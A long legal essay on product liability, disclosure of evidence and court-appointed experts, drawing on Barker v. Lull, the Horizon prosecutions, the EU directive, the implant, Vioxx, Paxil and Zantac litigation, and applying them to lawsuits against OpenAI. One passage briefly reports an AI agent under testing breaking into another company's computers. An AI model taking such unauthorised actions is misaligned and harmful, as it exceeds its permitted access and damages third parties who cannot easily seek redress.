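California shifted part of the burden to manufacturers long before the EU did. In 1970 Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when its load began to shift. He jumped off, and falling lumber injured him. He argued that the loader should have had outriggers, legs that steady the machine, among other safety features. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that the feasibility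 and cost of alternatives are "technical matters peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer".

This matters most when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. In the earlier safeguard example, the break-even point was 0.8 harms a year. If the tests are too poor to show whether the safeguard would prevent more or fewer than that, the developer loses in California, but the claimant loses in states that keep the burden of proof on the claimant. A California developer therefore has a reason to run good tests and keep the results.

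*Barker* governs the strict liability claims in the San Francisco cases against OpenAI if the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, but it does not shift the burden of proof in negligence claims. Before the burden shifts, the families have to prove causation, which may be their hardest task. The EU directive can help claimants with causation, but it shifts the burden of proof on whether the design is defective only in the situations listed in Article 10, while *Barker* shifts it in every strict liability case that reaches the risk-benefit test.

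### England's presumption about computers

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which favours whoever relies on the computer. Until 2000, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the machine was operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it seemed burdensome and out of date, and the older common-law presumption took its place.

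The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, charging them with theft and false accounting based on shortfalls recorded by Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Many of the accused said the software was wrong. To challenge the presumption, they needed evidence of faults, but the error records belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. In 2010 a court jailed Seema Misra, one of the accused, after her expert struggled to get the data he wanted.

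Only a civil case by 555 claimants brought enough of those records into court. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, citing failures to investigate and disclose, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

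Reform of the presumption itself has been slower. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat material produced by software, and it closed the consultation that April. The presumption remained in force for the rest of the year.

A presumption that software works is tolerable if the other side can inspect its error records. The presumption counted against the people accused over Horizon, and they did not have reliable access to the records. An English court that presumed an AI developer's monitoring system had worked properly would put an injured user in a similar position. The EU directive does not apply in England, although CMS's *Transposition Time* explains that Northern Ireland has to implement it.

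### Objections to the directive

A developer could comply with a disclosure order by handing over more material than the claimant can use. A family with one lawyer might face millions of log entries, and the court could not presume a defect on the ground that the developer failed to disclose evidence. The directive addresses this by letting courts demand that evidence be presented understandably, which is a good remedy where national law lets them order new summaries. But the defendant writes the summary, and it may be wrong, as the memory figure Toyota gave NASA was. A court should therefore let the claimant's expert check any summary against a sample of the underlying records.

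The new rules may also lead companies to settle weak claims. Searching training records is expensive, and a developer might rather pay a modest sum than show its evaluations to anyone. The plausibility test and the limits on disclosure should stop the weakest cases, and in most European countries the losing side pays at least part of the winner's legal costs, which discourages speculative suits. European courts also rarely award anything like the punitive damages against Tesla. The pressure to settle may be greater on claimants, who have medical bills and may be unable to wait years for a judgment. Settlements would also keep technical evidence private, since the directive's publication requirement covers only final judgments from member states' higher courts.

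A more basic complaint is that a company can be liable for a reasonable design. A developer that leaves out a safeguard that Hand's formula does not require might still have to compensate the person harmed, because the public may be entitled to expect a safer product. The European Union defends liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. A developer can spread the cost over millions of users, which an injured person cannot do.

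That is a sound reason to compensate people, but it means other developers can learn less from a finding of defect about what they should build. They can learn even less from a presumed defect, which may reflect only a missing document. Cases in which a developer tries to rebut a presumption will probably be the most useful for judging designs, because the developer then has to explain its choices and produce the tests behind them.

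Developers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have kept this defence in their laws or draft laws, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out. For AI, the word "accessible" could cause problems, because much of the most advanced knowledge about a model's failures may be in a rival's unpublished research.

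### National laws and the abandoned AI directive

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith counted three of the 27 that had done so by August: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another twelve had drafts. Germany became at least the fourth when its parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), which also reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Sweden will also be late, since the bill described in Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) would take effect on 1 January 2027.

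Delay matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law as far as possible to fit the directive, but they may be unable to create a disclosure procedure that their legislature has not enacted.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems, in some cases before a lawsuit began. It would also have let them presume, under certain conditions, that a developer's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The directive could have helped people and companies with losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as those from discrimination, where national law allowed a claim. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU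 law.

Members of the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called for new legislation. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a law that covers testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before.

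Van Sparrentak has identified a real gap. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers while a developer is still testing it, as happened to Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, that company cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive because only individuals can. The developer might also argue that it had not yet put the product on the market. The AI Act lets regulators investigate and fine the developer, but it does not compensate the victim. The company would have to sue under national law and prove fault, without the disclosure rights and presumptions that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have offered in some of these cases.

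## Court-appointed scientists in the breast implant litigation

American judges can appoint experts, as German judges usually do, but they generally let each side hire its own. The best-documented exception began in 1996, when Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to examine whether silicone breast implants caused disease, the central question in thousands of federal lawsuits. The scientists reached conclusions similar to those of other independent panels at the time, but the process took three years and cost more than $2 million.

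### How a judge appoints an expert

*Rule 706* of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs experts who will testify. It works like this:

1. One side asks for an expert, or the judge proposes one. Both sides can object and suggest names. The judge makes the choice, and the expert must agree to serve.
2. The judge explains the expert's duties, either in writing or at a conference that both sides can attend.
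3. The expert reports any findings to both sides, usually in writing.
4. Either side may take the expert's deposition, which means questioning the expert under oath before trial.
5. The judge or either side may call the expert to testify. Both sides may cross-examine, even the one that called the expert.
6. In most civil cases the parties pay, in proportions set by the judge, who can make the loser reimburse the winner at the end.

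The judge decides whether to tell the jury who chose the expert, and both sides can still call experts of their own.

Judges can also get outside help from technical advisers and special masters. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, traces these options to judges' inherent powers and to Rule 53 of the civil procedure rules. A technical adviser privately helps the judge understand the evidence and does not testify, so the parties may have no right to question the advice. A special master manages part of a case, for example by reviewing complicated accounts.

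### Four advisers in Oregon

Women with implants said that leaking silicone had given them connective tissue diseases such as lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), the Center's study of the litigation, compares how two judges handled the science.

Judge Robert Jones had about 70 of the cases in Oregon. When the manufacturers asked him to exclude the women's experts, he wanted help deciding. He made his cousin, a biochemist, a special master to search for neutral scientists, then appointed four of them as technical advisers. Even this small search was difficult, partly because most of Oregon's rheumatologists had endorsed a newspaper article denying any link between implants and disease, which ruled them out.

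Three of the advisers questioned both sides' experts at a hearing, and all four then wrote separate reports. Three of the four found little scientific support for the women's experts. The other, an epidemiologist, thought the women's epidemiologists had generally used accepted methods. Jones excluded the epidemiologists' testimony anyway, partly because none of their studies showed a large enough risk to prove causation under Oregon law.

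The law asked whether the implants had more likely than not caused a woman's disease. If women with implants get a disease at *R* times the usual rate, the share of their cases due to the implants is

(*R* − 1) / *R*,

which exceeds one half only when *R* is above 2. The advisers could say how well a study had measured *R*, but the threshold was a legal matter.

### Choosing a national panel

Pointer was managing the pre-trial work for the federal suits nationwide. The women's lawyers urged him to appoint a single national panel because they feared local judges would appoint their own panels and use them to keep the women's experts away from juries. One lawyer called the request an act of desperation. The manufacturers opposed it, although one had suggested a similar panel two years earlier.

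A six-member selection panel spoke to hundreds of scientists over about six months. It wanted active researchers who knew the relevant fields but had taken no position on implants, so it excluded anyone who had studied them. Many candidates, especially toxicologists, had worked for the manufacturers. One said on the phone that he had no conflict of interest, but when he had to certify this on a form, he disclosed that a defendant had paid him a five-figure sum for testifying six months earlier. All four scientists who eventually served had declined at least once.

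The scientists specialised in immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology. Pointer asked them whether published research gave a scientific basis for concluding that implants caused various diseases and symptoms, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with their answers. The selection panel had told them to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year. The parties then sent them more than 2,000 documents, and the scientists were still testifying two and a half years later.

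The panel reported in November 1998. Its epidemiologist found no association between implants and the connective tissue diseases, either separately or together. The toxicologist concluded that silicone did not make autoimmune disease more common or more severe in animals. The immunologist and the rheumatologist criticised the quality of many studies but found no sign of a distinctive silicone disease in them.

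Some critics thought the question was too narrow. California Healthline's *SILICONE IMPLANTS* quotes Diana Zuckerman of the Institute for Women's Policy Research, who accepted that the published studies showed no evidence of illness but said they gave only "a little bit of the story".

### The undisclosed $500

In early 1999 the women's lawyers discovered that one panel member had raised money from two of the manufacturers for a conference unrelated to implants. The scientist had disclosed a $5,000 contribution from one company but not $500 from another, and had also received $750 for attending a half-day meeting. A statistician who helped the scientist had funding from a foreign subsidiary of one of the companies, and nobody had screened the statistician.

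The women's lawyers asked Pointer to dismiss all four scientists and withdraw their report. They argued that companies now paid for so much research that a search for neutral scientists was pointless. Pointer refused. He found the scientist's work impartial and the omission understandable, since the conflict form told members to notify the selection panel of any changes, and that panel no longer existed. He also thought excluding everyone with industry contacts would rule out many of the best-qualified academics. But he let the women's lawyers question the scientist about the payments at length.

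Pointer described a "cultural chasm" between scientists, who try to judge research without considering who did it, and lawyers, who look for motives. His solution seems right for a small conflict like this one, because cross-examination let each side make its case about bias without discarding two years of work. The court could have avoided most of the trouble by telling the scientists whom to inform about new contacts and by screening their assistants.

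### What the two panels cost and changed

| | Oregon | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Experts' role | Technical advisers to one judge | Rule 706 witnesses for courts nationwide |
| Time | About 4 months | 3 years |
| Cost | $76,000 | About $2.3 million, including editing the video testimony |
| Cost per case | About $1,100 | About $84 |

The national panel's lawyers cost about $1.16 million, more than the panel itself. Pointer had appointed the lawyers because the scientists had little experience with litigation. The federal courts paid about $734,000 of the total, and the parties paid the rest.

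Pointer planned to use videotaped testimony from the four scientists in trials across the country. They testified in April 1999, but the tapes were still not fully edited in March 2001, and by then most cases had settled. The written report had more effect. Hooper and colleagues found that claims for connective tissue disease had dropped out of the settlement process, which lowered the amounts paid, and that judges were citing the report when they excluded experts. In one trial the judge did not let the jury hear the panel's findings. The jury awarded $10 million, and the judge overturned the verdict because it had no reliable scientific basis.

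Jones had suspended his own ruling until the national panel reported. His cases settled, so no appeals court ever reviewed his use of advisers.

### Why judges rarely appoint experts

Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, surveyed the active federal trial judges. Of the 431 who replied, only 86 had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and just over half of those had done so only once. But 87% of the judges who answered a question about usefulness thought such experts would help in at least some cases. The researchers asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, and many gave more than one reason:

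- 50 saw an appointment as an extraordinary step for unusual cases
- 39 wanted to respect the system in which each side presents its own evidence
- 14 mentioned the difficulty of finding someone neutral
- 14 mentioned the difficulty of paying the expert
- 13 said judges often learn too late that they need help
- 11 said judges were unfamiliar with the procedure

Payment is a particular problem when one side is poor, because the judge may have to charge the whole cost to the other side.

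Appointments seem to have remained uncommon. Cecil later told CancerNetwork that they were rare but increasing somewhat. Sidak (2013), in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, still described them as rare after Judge Richard Posner appointed him to assess damages. Bankruptcy may be an exception, since the practice guide *Chapter 5 Court-Appointed Experts Under Fed. R. Evid. 706* reports growing use of court-appointed experts there.

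### The influence of the court's expert

A court-appointed expert's biases may be harder to see than those of a party's expert, who has an obvious reason to favour that party. A jury may also assume that anyone the judge chose must be right. In 51 of 58 cases that judges described to Cecil and Willging, the result was consistent with the appointed expert's advice.

That figure is less worrying than it sounds. Judges tend to appoint an expert when the other evidence is missing or evenly balanced, so even a modest contribution can decide the outcome. The expert may also have been right. Laboratory experiments have not shown that mock jurors give extra weight to a court's expert. Most of the 58 cases had no jury, and a judge can ask the expert to explain a doubtful point. Tennessee still treats the risk as serious, and Tennessee Courts' *Rule 706* usually bars judges from choosing their own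 experts on issues that a jury will decide.

Jasanoff raises a different objection in *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation*, arguing that expert panels are too formulaic a solution because they don't account for the circumstances in which people produce scientific evidence. A panel can review only the studies that someone chose to carry out. This worries me less for implants, which many researchers had studied by 1998, than it would for a product whose maker holds most of the data.

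### Hearing both sides' experts together

Some courts get a similar benefit without appointing their own experts. Australian judges developed a procedure called concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing", which English courts also use. The two sides' experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. They then testify together. The judge takes them through each disputed point, and they can answer and question each other before the lawyers question them.

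Experts may be more careful in front of people who understand the subject. A defence lawyer in the implant litigation told Hooper and colleagues that the parties' experts made admissions before the panel's scientists that they would not normally have made during discovery. Joint testimony also avoids giving one person the court's endorsement. But it does little for a claimant who cannot afford an expert, and it works badly if only one expert has seen the developer's records.

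### What a panel could decide about an AI design

Like the implant cases, the lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco raise a question about causation, namely whether long conversations with a chatbot can cause a mental breakdown. A panel could review the published research, but OpenAI holds much of the relevant data. A panel that read only published work might find no basis for causation simply because the company had published little, so the judge would need to let the panel request usage records as well.

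A panel could not determine from journals whether GPT-4o had a defective design, because it would need OpenAI's confidential files. Outside scientists could check the implant report against the published studies, but they could not check a report based on those files, just as they could not repeat Barr's analysis of Toyota's code.

A case in the 1993 survey is a closer precedent. Opponents of a planned school for children with disabilities said the site was on a seismic fault. The defendants had refused to allow testing that might have settled the matter, and the two sides' experts contradicted each other. After the trial, the judge reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The judge ordered them, and they ruled out the danger. A court-appointed expert could likewise recommend tests of an AI model for the judge to order.

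The San Francisco proceeding is in a state court, where Rule 706 does not apply, but section 730 of California's Evidence Code lets a judge appoint experts to investigate, report and testify. The judge could ask them to compare the plaintiff's version of ChatGPT with one that OpenAI rejected, and to say whether the pre-launch tests justified the conclusions OpenAI drew from them.

The answers would supply much of the information needed to apply Hand's formula. The jury would still decide whether OpenAI had acted reasonably, just as Oregon law, not the advisers, set the threshold for causation. Limiting the experts to measurable questions would also reduce the harm if jurors deferred to them too readily.

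The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for judges published at the end of 2025, includes a chapter on AI. The chapter can help a judge understand how AI systems work and question evidence that depends on them, but it does not cover what a careful developer should have built.

Cost would be a bigger obstacle than it was for implants, since $2.3 million spread over 50 lawsuits is about $45,000 each. Delay would make the families wait longer, but a late report on a preserved model would still be accurate because the model does not change. The implant panel's testimony, by contrast, could become out of date as new studies appeared. Most of the implant scientists thought they could have finished in a year with firmer deadlines.

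### Who could serve

The implant panel's conflict rules would exclude most of the obvious candidates for an AI panel. The rules covered research funding from a party, public statements on the disputed issues, earlier research on the product and even close colleagues with ties to a party. They would rule out specialists who have worked for the company being sued, and academics who have taken its grants or computing credits or have already published opinions about sycophancy. A rival company's engineers would understand OpenAI's records, but OpenAI would reasonably object to letting them look.

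One solution is to choose experts from neighbouring fields, as the implant selectors did when they picked an epidemiologist who knew the research on breast cancer but not on implants. A statistician could judge whether OpenAI's tests supported its conclusions, and a psychiatrist could assess the conversations. The panel would probably still need someone who had trained large models. Requiring that person to disclose all ties and face cross-examination about them would be more realistic than excluding anyone with ties. The dispute over Tuhin Chakrabarty's funding in the copyright cases suggests that lawyers would question the expert thoroughly.

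### How far AI specialists agree

Even specialists without conflicts of interest may disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, and first had to measure how often human experts agree. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The study then measured how often researchers in one pair preferred the same proposal as those in the other.

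Before any discussion, the specialists agreed 53% of the time, little better than chance. The 77% estimate for human performance applies to 92 pairs of proposals selected for having a clear winner. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Even then, a second specialist would have preferred the other proposal about one time in four. A court that appoints one expert per field would never learn of such a disagreement. One of the implant scientists made a similar point when suggesting that Pointer should have appointed two per field.

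The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, which more time would fix. In 23% they had different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, and in 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. Experts judging an AI design could easily disagree for either of the last two reasons.

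Specialists in a design case would probably agree more often than the researchers in *TASTE* did, though nobody has measured this. They would have months to examine test results, whereas one reader on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Judgments about whether a safeguard worked are also easier to check than judgments about which research looks promising.

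The results are also relevant to joint testimony. Baig and colleagues found that discussion alone did not bring the researchers closer to those in the other pair. Overall agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. Among judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but the samples were so small that this could be due to chance. A judge who hears experts together should probably ask how confident each one is on every point, and not assume that they are right because they agree.

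### Experts who use ChatGPT

A judge who asked an AI model for a neutral opinion would have reason to doubt the answer. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences only 60% of the time, and in a design case the model's maker might be the defendant or a competitor.

Some experts already use AI to write their reports. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) described the ChatGPT prompts behind an expert's report defending 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* covered what appears to be the same case. A prompt like the one in Koebler's headline suggests that the expert chose the conclusion first and then asked for reasons, which the opposing lawyer could use to discredit him in cross-examination.

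*UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a British judge has told experts to be open about using AI, as the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, had recommended. Court-appointed experts should also keep their prompts. Pointer ruled that the implant scientists' notes were generally open to inspection, and the same reasoning would cover a conversation with a chatbot.

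## What the Vioxx and Paxil lawsuits found in company files

The scientists on the breast implant panel worked mainly from published research. That is risky when a company has run the studies and helped to write the articles. Lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil uncovered internal company documents showing that published reports had omitted or relabelled some of the harm found in the makers' trials.

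Drugs are the closest precedent for AI because the main evidence is data on how the product affects people, and the maker holds most of it. A patient who has a heart attack usually can't tell whether a pill caused it. But a drug maker must run controlled trials and submit the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the drug. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparison treatment, often a placebo, so a difference in outcomes too large to be chance shows the drug's effect. No US law requires such trials for chatbots. AI companies do test new versions on randomly chosen users, but mostly to learn whether people like them.

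### Vioxx and the missing heart attacks

The FDA approved Vioxx on 20 May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Its maker, Merck, promoted it as gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. In the VIGOR trial, Merck gave about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen, an older drug. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. The article reported fewer serious stomach problems among people on Vioxx, but 17 heart attacks, compared with 4 among those on naproxen. The full count for Vioxx was 20 heart attacks.

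The FDA posted the full count of heart attacks on its website in February 2001. Kesselheim and Avorn's *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* (2007) is therefore only partly right that a subpoena brought the omission to public attention five years after the article was published. The subpoena did produce a memo of 5 July 2000 showing that at least two of the article's authors knew of the three extra heart attacks more than four months before publication. Merck said the three came after a cut-off date it had fixed in advance for heart problems. But it had gone on counting stomach problems, where Vioxx did better, for another month.

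The VIGOR trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen had protected the heart and Vioxx had done no harm. Naproxen would have had to prevent four in every five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does, to explain why there were 20 on Vioxx and only 4 on naproxen. Scientists urged the FDA to ask for further safety trials, but the FDA only made Merck add precautions to the label.

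Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 after its own placebo-controlled trial, which no court had ordered, found nearly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events on the drug as on placebo. The trial's participants had a history of bowel polyps. Estimates of the drug's harm vary widely. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal, while *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives figures of about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths.

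### What Merck knew about deaths

Merck had also tested Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or milder memory problems. *Reporting mortality findings in trials of rofecoxib for Alzheimer disease* (2008), a paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, used documents from the lawsuits to compare Merck's internal analysis of two of these trials with the figures it sent the FDA. (Rofecoxib is the chemical name of Vioxx.)

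| | Deaths on Vioxx | Deaths on placebo | Ratio of death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal analysis, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 | 2.9 |
| Report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 | 1.7 |

In its internal analysis, Merck counted deaths among everyone assigned to each group, including people who had stopped taking their pills. For the FDA, it used an "on-treatment" method, which leaves out people who died well after stopping. This method can miss some of the deaths a drug causes if the drug makes patients ill enough to stop taking it.

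The published results of one trial show how much it matters which deaths are counted. During treatment or within 14 days of the last dose, 24 of 725 people in the Vioxx group died, against 15 of 732 in the placebo group, a ratio of 1.6. Another 17 people in the Vioxx group and 5 in the placebo group died later. Including these deaths raises the totals to 41 and 20 and the ratio to 2.1.

The method can't explain the whole gap in the table, though. An on-treatment count can't include more placebo deaths than a full count of the same data, so the two sets of figures must also cover different dates or patients.

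Merck's journal articles on the two trials, published in 2004 and 2005, described Vioxx as "well tolerated". They listed deaths but did not test whether the difference between groups could be due to chance. A careful reader could have added up the deaths. For a negligence claim, though, the date of Merck's own analysis matters as much as the result, and only the lawsuits revealed that Merck had done that analysis in April 2001, more than three years before it withdrew the drug.

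Other researchers used about 250 of the court documents to investigate who wrote Merck's articles. Merck employees or hired writers often prepared a draft, and the company then recruited an academic to appear as an author. Of 24 articles reporting trials, 22 disclosed Merck's funding, but only 36 of 72 review articles disclosed either the company's sponsorship or payments to the author. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes Jeffrey Lisse, first author of the report on another Vioxx trial, as saying that "the initial paper was written at Merck".

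Merck replied that the *JAMA* papers were "false, misleading or lack[ing] context", according to the trade magazine MM+M (2008). Several of the researchers had worked for the plaintiffs' lawyers, which gave them access to the documents and a reason to read them unfavourably. Still, the 34 and 12 deaths were in Merck's own analysis.

A company that ghostwrites much of the literature on its product also influences what experts can say in court, because judges treat publication in a peer-reviewed journal as a sign that a method is reliable. AI developers are in a similar position, since they publish many of the studies of their own models.

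### The Vioxx verdicts

In August 2005 a Texas jury awarded $253 million to the widow of a man who had taken Vioxx. A state cap on punitive damages would have cut this to about $26 million, and an appeals court later overturned the verdict. Merck won most of the trials that followed. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits, without admitting fault.

Juries disagreed partly because each claimant had to prove that Vioxx, and not age, smoking or high blood pressure, had caused a particular heart attack. The result could depend on which clinical trial was used. Under the formula from the Oregon implant cases, (*R* − 1) / *R*, the polyp trial's ratio of 1.92 puts the share of cases due to Vioxx at 48%, just short of more likely than not, while VIGOR's ratio of about 5 puts it at 80%. Merck's files were good evidence of what the company knew, but they could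 not establish what caused a particular person's heart attack.

### Paxil and Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested Paxil on depressed teenagers in Study 329, which had 275 participants. A 2001 article on the trial called the drug generally well tolerated and effective for adolescents.

The company had named eight measures of success in its protocol, the plan it wrote before the trial. Paxil beat the placebo on none of them. The article emphasised four other measures on which Paxil did better, and critics later counted at least 27 that the company had tried. If 27 independent measures each have a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one is

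1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75%.

Measures of depression overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a company that tries enough of them will probably find something to report. In a 1998 memo that leaked in early 2004, SmithKline staff wrote that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trial had failed to show that Paxil worked.

New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for consumer fraud in June 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported its trials in children. GSK replied that federal law restricted what it could tell doctors about a use the FDA had not approved. It settled that August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online.

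Kesselheim and Avorn credit the suit and related investigations with the release of the data. The FDA warning about suicidal behaviour that they say followed is dated March 2004, before Spitzer sued, and British regulators had advised against Paxil for under-18s in 2003. The suit's clearer achievement was the duty to post trial results. In September 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and in 2007 Congress required companies to report many trial results on a public website.

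### How outsiders reanalysed the trial

In 2015 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published a reanalysis of Study 329 by researchers outside GSK. They worked in stages:

1. They took the original protocol and GSK's full internal report of the trial, which the company had posted online, and obtained the data on individual patients.
2. They recalculated the results for the measures named in the protocol. On the main depression scale, scores fell by 10.7 points on Paxil and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could easily be chance.
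3. They asked for the case report forms, which doctors had filled in during the trial. GSK let them read about 77,000 pages through a remote connection that showed one screen at a time.
4. They compared these forms with the company's list of side effects and reclassified events that they thought it had mislabelled.

In the last stage, the researchers counted 11 teenagers on Paxil with suicidal or self-harming behaviour, where the 2001 article had listed five. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* gives the example of events recorded as "mood lability" that the researchers classed as suicidality. They concluded that the trial showed that Paxil was neither effective nor safe for adolescents.

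The team had read the forms for only 34% of the participants, mostly people who had dropped out or had known side effects. This took about 1,000 hours, or nearly 11 hours per patient. They could have missed problems in the other two thirds. Some of the team had also testified against drug makers. But anyone who doubts their work can compare it with the protocol and apply for access to the same data.

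Publicly funded studies can also depart from their protocols. Working under the same initiative as the Study 329 team, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025) reanalysed patient data from a US government-funded study of antidepressants. In *Restoring STAR*D*, they say that the study's major publications deviated from the planned analysis.

In the suits against OpenAI, chat logs are the nearest equivalent to case report forms. A developer may sort conversations into categories such as "distress" or "self-harm" and report only the totals. An expert checking those labels needs to read a sample of the conversations, preferably including some the company did not flag.

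### Lawsuits as a check on regulators

Kesselheim and Avorn looked at eight drugs and argued that lawyers and their clients often act as "drug safety researchers of last resort". Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol was linked to 31 deaths. By 1999, Bayer had received reports suggesting that Baycol carried ten times the risk of severe muscle damage found with similar drugs, but it did not process them all. One official wrote of the FDA that "if we don't have it, we can't give it to them". The maker of Rezulin, a diabetes drug, had described abnormal liver tests as three times the normal level when some were more than 20 times that level.

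Sometimes a regulator has the evidence but withholds it. At the maker's request, the FDA refused to release trial data on the painkiller Bextra because they were trade secrets. It released most of the safety information only after the consumer group Public Citizen sued.

These examples show that lawsuits can uncover hidden risks, but not how often they do. Kesselheim and Avorn chose drugs that had already led to litigation, and they accept that new trials and doctors' experience also changed how people used the drugs. In 2007, before the *JAMA* papers appeared, some critics argued that the Vioxx suits had added little knowledge about the drug. Merck's own trial, rather than the lawsuits, did end sales.

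Hindsight is a more lasting problem. Lawyers can search millions of pages for the most damaging sentence, and a jury that knows the outcome may read an ordinary doubt as a warning. The same risk arises with social media companies' internal research. A court can reduce this risk by asking for the rest of the discussion and how many similar reports turned out to be harmless.

Lawsuits can also drive a safe product off the market. In the late 1970s people began suing over Bendectin, a morning sickness pill that they blamed for birth defects. *Daubert* was one of these cases. The maker won most of its trials but stopped selling the pill in 1983 because of the legal costs. Later studies found no measurable risk to the baby, and the same combination of ingredients returned to the US market in 2013.

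Smirniotopoulos (2017) proposes a no-fault scheme that would compensate people injured by drugs and collect reports of injuries. It would spare patients a long dispute over blame, but few would have a reason to search a company's files.

### Zantac and the limits of expert evidence

The lawsuits over the heartburn drug Zantac raise the opposite worry from the Vioxx suits, that claimants may sue before they have good evidence. They began in 2019, when Valisure, a private laboratory, reported finding up to 3 million nanograms of NDMA, a probable carcinogen, in ranitidine, the drug's active ingredient. The FDA's daily limit for NDMA is 96 nanograms.

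Judge Robin Rosenberg wrote in the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on All Pending Daubert Motions and Defendants' Summary Judgment Motion* (2022) that Valisure got that result by heating the drug to 266°F, and that it found no NDMA at body temperature. The FDA's tests found far less NDMA than Valisure's, but some pills were still above the limit, so the agency asked makers to withdraw the drug in 2020. The FDA estimated that taking 96 nanograms of NDMA every day for 70 years would cause one extra cancer in 100,000 people.

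The claimants dropped Valisure's results and hired a chemist. He had found about as much NDMA as the FDA had before they hired him, and his results rose more than tenfold afterwards. Rosenberg excluded all the claimants' experts on whether ranitidine can cause cancer, noting that no scientist outside the litigation had concluded that it can. The claimants could not prove their case without experts, so she ruled for the companies. Law360 had reported roughly 50,000 claims in the federal proceeding, most of them registered by people who had not yet filed a lawsuit.

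*Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Trial Court Decision on Zantac Expert Testimony* (Brothers and Harmon, 2025) reports that nearly 75,000 people sued over Zantac in Delaware state court, and that almost 80% of them had first registered in the federal proceeding.

| Date | Court | Decision on the claimants' experts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Federal court, Florida | Excluded them and ended the cases |
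| May 2024 | Delaware trial court | Let them testify |
| July 2025 | Delaware Supreme Court | Reversed the trial court |
| April 2026 | Delaware trial court | Dismissed over 80,000 claims for lack of expert evidence |
| July 2026 | Florida state appeals court | Upheld their exclusion in one man's case |

*Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Jones, 2026) explains the dismissals in Delaware. The two sides had agreed to argue early about whether Zantac could cause cancer at all, and to be bound by the answer. The claimants had seen Rosenberg's criticisms before they chose their evidence, so Judge Jones would not let them start again. People who sued after 1 December 2025 may still offer new evidence. The source for the July ruling is King & Spalding (2026), a law firm that represented one of the companies.

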